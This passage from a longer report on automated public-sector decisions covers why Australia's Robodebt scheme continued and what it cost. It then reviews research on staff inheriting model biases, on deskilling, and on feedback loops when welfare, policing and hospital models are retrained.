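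### Why the scheme continued until 2019

The Royal Commission concluded that stopping the scheme was never an option because of the focus on savings, numbers and "fulfilling the promises made under the [budget] measures". It accepted that the minister who made the 2017 changes believed Cabinet's decision obliged him to keep the scheme's basic features, but said he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a more senior minister.

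The expected savings cannot fully explain why the scheme continued. While it was running, it became clear that the scheme would never raise the expected sums, and a government that cared only about money might have dropped it then. The Royal Commission also describes a minister who wanted to save face, officials who were afraid to report bad news, and others who hid the legal problems. These motives are hard to separate from the budget, because announcing that the debts were unreliable would have embarrassed the government and left a gap in its forecasts.

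The two extensions fit Pierson's definition of path dependence, since each added savings that a later budget would have to replace. The government kept the system running despite critical tribunal rulings and an Ombudsman's investigation. Then two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Eight weeks later, on 19 November 2019, the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. The need to replace the savings made stopping expensive, but it did not prevent the government from stopping once it expected to lose in court.

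### What the scheme saved and cost

The final accounts in the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cover the years from 2014–15 to 2021–22:

| | Million Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budgets | 4,772 |
| Estimated actual savings | 406 |
| Estimated costs | 971 |
| Net loss | 565 |

The scheme delivered about 8.5% of the promised savings. Its costs include those of suspending it and winding it back, so part of the loss came from its unlawfulness. But even if the scheme had cost nothing, its savings would have been more than A$4.3 billion below the government's forecasts.

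The savings were already falling short before the courts became involved. According to the Royal Commission, the website had failed, which forced the department to pay for staff, and the original estimate had exaggerated both the number of debts and their average size. Nobody knows how many debts proved too small to cover the cost of collecting them once people had found their payslips.

### Three decades of savings demands

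The Royal Commission traces the scheme to a few officials under pressure to find savings in 2014 and 2015. A 2024 study by Jacob Priergaard, a researcher at the Australian National University, looks much further back. It finds that governments had introduced new measures to check on welfare recipients almost every year for decades (summarised in ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*).

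Priergaard attributes this to Australia's budget process. Each year the prime minister, the treasurer and the finance minister set priorities, and their departments then negotiate with the rest of the government. For decades the priorities have included lower spending, so every agency has to find savings and offset any new spending. Human Services could do this only by becoming more efficient or checking recipients more strictly, because Social Services set the policy on who was entitled to a benefit and how much they received.

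Data-matching seemed the least harmful way to do so, and the department gradually automated more of it. Robodebt was the first version to automate everything from the calculation to the debt notice. By then, according to ANU, officials no longer asked whether to do more checks, only which ones to do next.

This helps to explain why officials with a backlog of 866,857 matches thought of it as money. It explains less well why the disaster happened when it did, since the yearly demands had existed for about 30 years without producing anything on this scale. The study accepts that the budget process did not make Robodebt inevitable and does not excuse breaking the law.

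More controversially, Priergaard claims that the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme cannot prevent another Robodebt unless the government also reforms the budget process. Six of the recommendations concern budgets. The first four would make departments tell Cabinet whether a proposal needs a change in the law and what legal advice they have received. The other two would make them document the assumptions behind their savings estimates and give these to the Department of Finance to test.

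These last two might well have helped in 2015. An analyst at Finance who saw the assumptions could have asked why the department expected so many people to reply, or how much money was left after the earlier manual reviews. But a tested estimate is still a savings target, and none of the six recommendations would end the yearly demand for savings, so the criticism seems right on that point.

The criticism is less fair on the split between policy and delivery, which Priergaard also wants to address. The Royal Commission did recommend an immediate and full review of how the government organises the social services portfolio, including the status of Services Australia (formerly Human Services), but it did not say what the new structure should be.

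The government replied to the Royal Commission in November 2023, nine months before the study came out. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. For example, it preferred to give Cabinet short summaries of legal problems instead of the full legal advice. It also agreed to document savings assumptions and share them with Finance.

The *Government Response* also concedes that the recommendations alone are not enough to prevent another Robodebt, but it gives a different reason from Priergaard's. Quoting the Royal Commissioner, it says that prevention depends on "the will of the government of the day", and it blames the previous government for neglecting public institutions. Its replies to the six budget recommendations promise better information for Cabinet and Finance but do not change the savings that agencies have to find.

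The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government had carried out the first five budget recommendations by February 2026. The commission considers the measures sufficient to prevent a repeat of the corrupt conduct it found, in which officials misled other parts of government. Priergaard's broader concern is that, under the new rules, a department could describe a plan for stricter checks honestly and attach sound legal advice, but still have chosen the plan because it had no other way to meet that year's target.

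## What staff learn from a faulty model

Institutions often rely on staff who work beside a model to catch its mistakes. Those staff also learn from the model, and what they learn can cause errors after it is corrected. A caseworker may have adopted the model's mistake as her own judgement. She may have had so little practice at judging claims unaided that she does badly when the office switches the model off. Or she may have learned which of the old model's recommendations to distrust, and that knowledge may be wrong for the new one.

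### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when the available evidence contradicts it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes it from complacency, which means not monitoring a system closely enough. A complacent person can also miss a problem when the system gives no advice.

In a laboratory study, a program that gave advice on diagnosing technical faults worked well at first and then made faulty recommendations. All the participants were complacent to some extent, in that they did not look up enough of the information that would have exposed the bad advice. Working conditions probably make this worse. Adensamer and colleagues note that employers expect staff with such a tool to decide faster, but still hold them responsible for the decisions.

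Correcting the model solves the problem of automation bias, since staff who accept whatever it recommends will start accepting better recommendations. Errors are harder to fix when staff have learned them from the model and keep making them after it is corrected.

### Repeating the error without the model

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue samples. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and the volunteers had to decide which colour was more common. Some also saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. These were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The task was easy enough that people working alone misjudged only about 6% of these samples.

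In the second of three experiments, 199 people judged 60 samples, some with help from the assistant, which was wrong about 10 of them. The people who had its help misjudged 35% of those 10. Everyone then judged 25 more samples alone. On samples of the type the assistant had got wrong, the people who had used it misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for those who had never seen it. Excluding the errors people make anyway, a little under half of the assistant's effect remained after it was removed.

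The effect was more persistent in the third experiment, which had 197 volunteers. The screen showed whether the assistant was on or off. Volunteers who started with the assistant misjudged 37% of the critical samples with its help and 33% afterwards without it. The other half worked alone first, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they got the assistant, so having just done the task well by themselves did not protect them.

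The error also spread to images the assistant had never judged. Some of the later images had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the assistant classified an average of 2.9 of 5 such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for the others. The effect size was 0.37, meaning the gap between the averages was about a third of the typical spread between individuals. In the third experiment, the effect size was 0.61.

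In the third experiment, 81% of volunteers said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations. Evidently, people can notice that a model makes mistakes without knowing which of their own judgements it has affected.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. The volunteers may have learned a new rule from the assistant, or they may have been slow to resume examining the images carefully. The second effect would wear off with time, but a learned rule could last. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly over 40 unaided samples, which fits a learned rule better. But the volunteers were not doctors, nobody told them whether their answers were right, and the unaided phase followed within minutes. The lack of feedback may make the experiment more like a benefits caseworker's job than a doctor's, because a doctor may eventually find out that a diagnosis was wrong, while a caseworker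 who wrongly stops a payment may never hear about it.

### Drifting towards the model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that rules out simple copying. The researchers showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad, because it relied on the slight bias in otherwise noisy data.

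Another 50 people then worked with the network. They answered each set before seeing the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers matter most because they could not have copied them from the network. This group answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. While working with it, they gave that as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average (an effect size of 0.84), and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks.

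A similar group that saw other people's answers did not drift. The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased than a person's and partly because they were labelled as a network's. When the researchers passed the network off as another participant, people still drifted, but only to 55.3%.

The researchers repeated the test with moving dots. People estimated what percentage of the dots moved to the right, and a biased program gave answers about 25 points too high. Among 120 participants, the average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an effect size of 0.28. When 50 others worked for longer and only with the biased program, the bias grew by 5 points, an effect size of 0.72. Participants thought an accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equally large effects.

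A third test used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. The 100 participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. People who instead looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

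These are small shifts in quick judgements, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long they last. They could still matter in an office, where staff are exposed to a model for much longer. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of quarterly filers flagged as high risk may come to find uneven wages suspicious in themselves. Retraining the model does not change her mind, and she may apply the same suspicion to claims the model has never scored.

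### Correcting the staff as well as the model

People can also learn from an accurate model. In the dots experiment, working with an accurate program cut the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Each of the 120 participants used an accurate, a biased and a noisy program in varying order, so some used the accurate one after the biased one. While people worked with the accurate program, their average bias was 1.3 points, not significantly different from their starting bias. This suggests that using a corrected model may gradually reduce the bias people learned from the faulty one. The evidence is weak, because the average includes people who hadn't yet used the biased program, and people used each program for only 30 trials.

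Telling people about the error would be quicker. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the tissue task with warnings. In the first experiment, some volunteers read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The second and third experiments used a general reminder that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of sample that the assistant always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

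| Experiment | What volunteers read | Errors with the assistant | Errors alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| Second | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| Third | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | general warning, but no assistant at any point | 4% | 6% |

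The warned groups did better every time, and describing the same accuracy as a failure rate seemed to help more than describing it as a success rate. But the evidence that warnings protect people after they stop using the assistant is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first and third experiments, the differences between warned and unwarned volunteers in the unaided phase were not statistically significant. The warnings also did not clearly stop people from extending the assistant's bias to ambiguous samples.

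All these warnings came before people used the assistant, and none of them identified the type of sample it got wrong. When an office has just corrected its model, its staff have already absorbed the error, but the office can tell them exactly what it was. It could show caseworkers a set of old quarterly-filer claims with the right answers and have them judge similar ones. That seems more promising than a general reminder, but neither Vicente and Matute nor Glickman and Sharot tested it.

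### Losing practice

People can also get worse at a task because a good model does part of it for them. This matters for corrections because an institution that finds a serious fault in a model may switch it off and ask its staff to do the whole task themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

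The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

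On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. A centre that compared "on" days with "off" days would have seen a gain of about 3 points, even though the same doctors had done at least as well before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group were often using AI in their other procedures.

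The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The centres performed 1,382 relevant procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients coming off the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common before age 60. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

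The decline was also steepest where detection had been highest; at one centre, the rate fell by 12 points from 39.7%. Some of that drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

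In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a different interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or misleading. Doctors in the Polish study found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods. This is consistent with this interpretation, but the totals of about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second are too small to settle the matter. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish team called its study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

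A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using detection software. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

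| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

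The Polish study measured doctors who were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software much, since it didn't raise their detection rate and some found its sound signal disturbing. If so, using it probably didn't weaken their skills.

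The results also conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and all of them were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss. On present evidence, a hospital that switches off faulty detection software can expect its doctors to manage, but it would be wise to check their results in the first months.

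### When a better model makes the team worse

Some staff avoid both problems. They keep their own judgement and learn where the model fails. An update can make this knowledge useless, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right.

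Suppose a benefits office handles 100 claims, 80 from people whose employers file wages monthly and 20 from people whose employers file quarterly. The old model is right about all the monthly filers and wrong about all the quarterly ones. The caseworkers have noticed this, so they accept its recommendations for monthly filers and check the quarterly filers by hand, getting 18 of the 20 right. Together, the model and the staff get 98 claims right, compared with 80 for the model alone.

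The office then considers two updates that each get 90 claims right. Update A handles all the quarterly filers correctly but makes 10 new mistakes, all on monthly filers with two jobs. Update B fixes half of the old mistakes and makes no new ones. If the caseworkers carry on as before, the results are as follows.

| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the model gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
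| Compatibility with the old model | | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% | 80 ÷ 80 = 100% |
| Monthly filers decided correctly, on the model's advice | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Quarterly filers decided correctly, by hand | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Claims the office gets right | 98 | 88 | 98 |

After update A, the model gets 10 more claims right, but the office gets 10 more wrong. The caseworkers accept the model's new mistakes on monthly filers because it used to be reliable for them, and they spend their time checking quarterly filers, whom it now handles perfectly. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people repeatedly made decisions with an AI adviser, and a more accurate but incompatible update also lowered the team's performance.

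Bansal and colleagues propose changing how developers train the new model. Training normally minimises the model's errors, and they add a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. Developers choose how heavy the penalty is. A heavier one makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate overall. They tested this on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

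Compatibility is mainly worth making sacrifices for while staff still follow their old habits. Update A would be the better choice if the caseworkers learned its weakness. They could then accept its advice on quarterly filers and check the 10 people with two jobs by hand. If they got 9 of those right, the office would decide 99 claims correctly. To learn the weakness, they would need someone to tell them about the change. The new mistakes would also have to follow a pattern they could recognise, because they couldn't learn to predict random ones.

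The measure also depends on which decisions count as correct. Toeslagen's model was trained on the decisions of reviewers who stopped a whole benefit over small shortfalls. An updated model that no longer flagged parents for such shortfalls would have looked incompatible when judged against those decisions, even though the parents needed that change.

### Staff who override a faulty score

People can sometimes catch a model's errors, though the laboratory results might suggest otherwise. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of a tool that scores the family's risk. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have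 seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

Later research on the same tool is consistent with this. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a study which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding some of them.

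The screeners did better than the volunteers in the tissue experiments partly because they had heard the caller's account, which gave them information the tool lacked. They were also professionals dealing with real families. Experience may have helped too. The volunteers in the third tissue experiment gained nothing from working alone first, but forty practice images are hardly comparable to years on a hotline.

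The type of error probably matters too. A technical fault can give an obviously troubled family a low score, which looks odd to anyone who knows how the tool normally behaves. The tissue assistant made the same mistake every time, so the mistake became part of its normal behaviour. Screeners might not have noticed an error either if their tool had consistently overrated one kind of family from the start.

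Screeners can also override wrong scores more often than right ones without improving decisions overall. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases, and screeners override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. They correct 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations but overturn 8 of the 80 right ones, so 80 decisions are still right. Screeners' ability to recognise bad scores is therefore consistent with Osoba and colleagues' account of other caseworkers who override a tool more often than the evidence justifies.

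Correcting the tool changes this balance. If the agency improves it so that it is right in 90 of 100 cases and the screeners keep the same habits, they correct 4 of the 10 remaining errors and wrongly override 9 good recommendations. The agency ends up with 85 correct decisions, which is better than before but worse than the tool alone. Screeners would have to override the tool less often to get the full benefit, and they have no reason to do so unless they know it has improved.

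That knowledge can be hard to get. Saxena and Guha report that the Allegheny screeners were given very little information about how their tool worked and made a game of learning more about it together. Anything they learned applied to the version they had at the time.

Overriding scores also takes work. Saxena and Guha observed another child-welfare agency for two years and saw caseworkers do "repair work" when algorithms disrupted their decisions and procedures. The caseworkers did this on top of their ordinary duties, with little time to spare. An agency that has cut staff because it expects savings from a model may have nobody free to do it. An override also corrects only one case, so the next family with the same fault in its data gets the same wrong score, and its screener may have less time to question it.

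## Retraining on data that the old model shaped

An office that finds a fault in a machine learning model usually retrains it on recent cases. But the old model affected which of those cases staff examined, and sometimes what happened to the people involved. The new model can therefore learn the old error from the data, even after analysts have removed its original cause. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that analysts later use to judge or retrain it.

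### Two districts with the same amount of fraud

Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent in both district A and district B. The old model wrongly rates A as riskier, so the office carries out 800 of its 1,000 yearly inspections in A and 200 in B. Inspectors recognise every fraud they come across, so they find 40 cases in A and 10 in B.

If analysts train a new model on these counts, it will rate A as four times worse than B and assign 800 inspections to A again. Next year the inspectors will again find about 40 cases in A and 10 in B. The office will then have two years of records that seem to confirm the mistake.

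Dividing by the number of inspections solves the problem here, because 40 out of 800 and 10 out of 200 are both 5%. A model trained on rates would treat the districts alike. But rates can also mislead. In every row of the table below, the true rate is 5% in both districts.

| Situation | Found in A | Found in B | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strict inspectors, claims picked at random | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 5% |
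| No inspections in B | 50 of 1,000 | 0 of 0 | 5% | unknown |
| Stricter inspectors in A | 64 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 8% | 5% |
| Inspectors in B follow up tips | 40 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 5% | 20% |

The office inspects no claims in B, so it cannot calculate a rate there, and a program that fills the gap with a zero will treat B as free of fraud. In the third row, inspectors have heard that A is a bad district and record some honest mistakes there as fraud. Toeslagen's model also learned from overly strict decisions. In the last row, the inspectors in B work well, but the claims they check are not typical of the district.

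### Runaway loops in predictive policing

Counts keep the wrong allocation going when the districts are equal, but they can do worse and create a runaway feedback loop when the districts differ slightly. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved that this can happen with software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

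In the basic model, one officer patrols one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in the first neighbourhood and black balls for crimes recorded in the second. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If she sees a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

When the crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols depends only on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with 40 red balls for the first neighbourhood and 10 black balls for the second, the first neighbourhood will on average end up with 80% of patrols, although it should get half. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with 11% eventually gets all the patrols.

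A simpler version of the inspection office shows why. Suppose it starts with 500 inspections in each district, the fraud rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and it divides each year's inspections in proportion to the fraud cases found in each district the year before. The ratio of B's inspections to A's then grows by 10% a year. B gets 72% of the inspections after ten years and 95% after thirty.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. For the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of them. The model eventually sent all patrols there. Residents' reports of crime helped, because people can report crimes even where police aren't patrolling. But when reports and police discoveries had equal weight, the allocation still settled on the wrong share. Simulations with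 PredPol, a commercial program, varied widely between runs.

These results come from simulations, and the urn model does not exactly match how a police force behaves. A commander, for example, would presumably notice that a neighbourhood had received no patrols for months. However, it is optimistic to assume, as the model does, that police discover crime and residents report it in proportion to the true rate.

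### Outcomes that nobody observes

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper whose main example is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have missed a hearing.

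The problem has a compact statement in De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the recorded facts about a claim, Y = 1 mean that it is fraudulent, and D = 1 mean that someone inspected it. The office wants to know

P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of fraud given the facts,

but its data only give it

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of fraud given the facts *and* an inspection.

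The two agree if inspectors pick claims at random, but they can differ widely if inspectors act on tips or hunches that aren't recorded in the database.

Selective labels also make a new model hard to test. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company whose loan officers decided on applications. When the model would have refused someone the officers had approved, the repayment records showed which decision was right. When it would have approved someone they had refused, there was no loan and no repayment record. If, out of every 100 applicants, the model would approve 15 whom the officers refused, those approvals could add anywhere from 0 to 15 bad loans to its total.

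Recent work reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. D'Amour explains a 2025 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial in which only some officers have AI help. The two groups approve different people, so the lender sees more outcomes than it would from either group alone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers, but only by assuming that the recorded facts fully explain who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The tips in B violate the first assumption, and a district without inspections violates the second.

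An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 83,311 reports to the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline, where the county learns what happened to a family only if a call screener refers the report for investigation. They altered the data so that screeners correctly rejected every report in a large group. A model trained on the remaining reports overestimated the risk in the rejected group, but it seemed accurate when tested on reports that the county had investigated. The researchers saw little sign of this in the unaltered data, which suggests that selective labels are sometimes harmless.

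### Predictions that change the outcome

With selective labels, the fraud in B exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Some predictions, however, influence the outcome they aim to predict, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls these performative. In its example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and for every percentage point of predicted risk, the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the true risk by half a point. The bank predicts 8%, and the added interest raises defaults to 12%. It retrains, predicts 12%, and 14% default. After further rounds, the prediction settles at 16%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, because 16% do default, but half of that risk comes from the bank's own interest rates.

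In the paper's notation, θ stands for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ).

Each retraining picks the settings that minimise the average loss on data produced under the current settings. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it shaped gives back the same model, as happens at 16% in the bank example. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The bank meets the second condition because raising the predicted risk by one percentage point raises the actual risk by only half a point. If it raised the actual risk by two points, the predictions would keep rising.

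A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build models that influence outcomes and whose predictions no practical test can distinguish from the real results. An institution therefore can't treat a retrained model's accuracy as evidence that the feedback is harmless.

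In medicine the effect is usually the opposite, because doctors treat people with high scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% if untreated and 10% if treated. A score of 30% might be stable, because it leads to milder treatment than she needs, which leaves her risk at 30%, so the score looks right.

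### Retraining hospital models

Hospital researchers have studied two ways a model can spoil its own training data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines false alarms that lead to the outcome they predicted. For example, a model may wrongly predict that an intensive-care patient will die. If doctors then switch him to palliative care and he dies, his record will support the prediction. The benefits office did something similar when it counted the school cook's case as a confirmed overpayment.

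Adam and colleagues used two decades of intensive-care records to simulate updating models every year. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death was recorded as a death. The models deteriorated, and complex ones did so faster than simple ones because they fitted the false deaths more closely. Such a model can seem stable or even improving when judged by the recorded outcomes. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal the problem, because unseen predictions don't change outcomes.

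The alert threshold also mattered. The threshold with the best initial score on a common accuracy measure gave false alarms for 19% of patients who would survive. A threshold that gave false alarms for 9% scored slightly worse at first but generally did better over the years.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used a simulation to study correct alarms in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; journal version 2023). If a model flags a dying patient and the doctors save her, her record shows dangerous test results followed by survival. A new model trained on many such records will learn to underestimate the danger of those results.

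The researchers had data on 130,000 critical-care admissions in two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if the alerts had worked, then retrained the model and repeated the process. They always set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. The simulated share of correct alerts that saved a patient ranged from 5% to 75%.

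At the 5% setting, one round of retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors who correctly get no alert, from 44% to 27%. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Performance then roughly levelled off. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value after one retraining.

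A model can also spoil the data used to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that prevented kidney injuries, some of which would have led to death, and then trained a new model to predict death. At the lowest setting, the tool changed only 18 of 1,074 recorded deaths, but the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%.

The patients in this simulation were real, but the effects of the alerts were invented. To represent neglect, the researchers also changed the record to a death for 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe. These added deaths may explain much of the damage at the 5% setting. If 100 out of 1,000 patients die, that setting removes four or five deaths from the records, and neglect adds about four among patients who looked healthy. A model that has to catch 90% of deaths must then lower its threshold far enough to catch some of these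 patients, which produces many false alarms. The simulation shows that a few misleading records can do a lot of damage, but its percentages aren't a forecast for any particular hospital.

Field evidence is scarce and points to a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts using patients' charts and surveys of clinicians. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The findings best fit a model whose correct alerts prevent about 10% of the bad outcomes.

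The team then simulated retraining with rates like these. Each round reduced AUC, the ranking measure from the Epic sepsis study, by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues had found that AUC fell by 9.5% after one round, with only half as many outcomes prevented. The Toronto result comes from a poster about one hospital, and its retraining was simulated too. Still, a hospital that has measured how often its alerts change outcomes has a much better basis for deciding whether to retrain.

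Not retraining a model also causes problems, because patients and treatments change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using six years of past records. Retraining it twice a year raised its AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The model presumably hadn't influenced any decisions in those records, so the test showed the benefits of retraining without the effects of training on data the model had shaped.

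Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the American property website Zillow. Zillow's published price estimates seem to have influenced sale prices, with overestimates pushing them up. The next version of the model would have learned from those sales.

### Recording the model's influence

The easiest remedy is to record which decisions the model affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by a model's predictions. Analysts can then leave those patients' affected records out of the training data or mark them so that retraining can account for the old model's influence.

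It can be hard to tell whether an alert changed a doctor's decision, because she may not know what she would have done without it. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting their work.

Leaving records out also has drawbacks. In Adam and colleagues' tests on intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was to drop every patient the model had flagged. That removes most of the high-risk patients, the ones the hospital most needs to learn about. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. But some of those flags were ordinary false alarms, and a model retrained without those patients may overestimate the risk of similar people. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, neither marking nor dropping records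 restored the lost specificity.

Software that searches for corrupted records is no substitute for keeping track of which records the old model influenced. Adam and colleagues tried three such methods on credit data, and none did better than chance at finding the corrupted records.

### Reweighting

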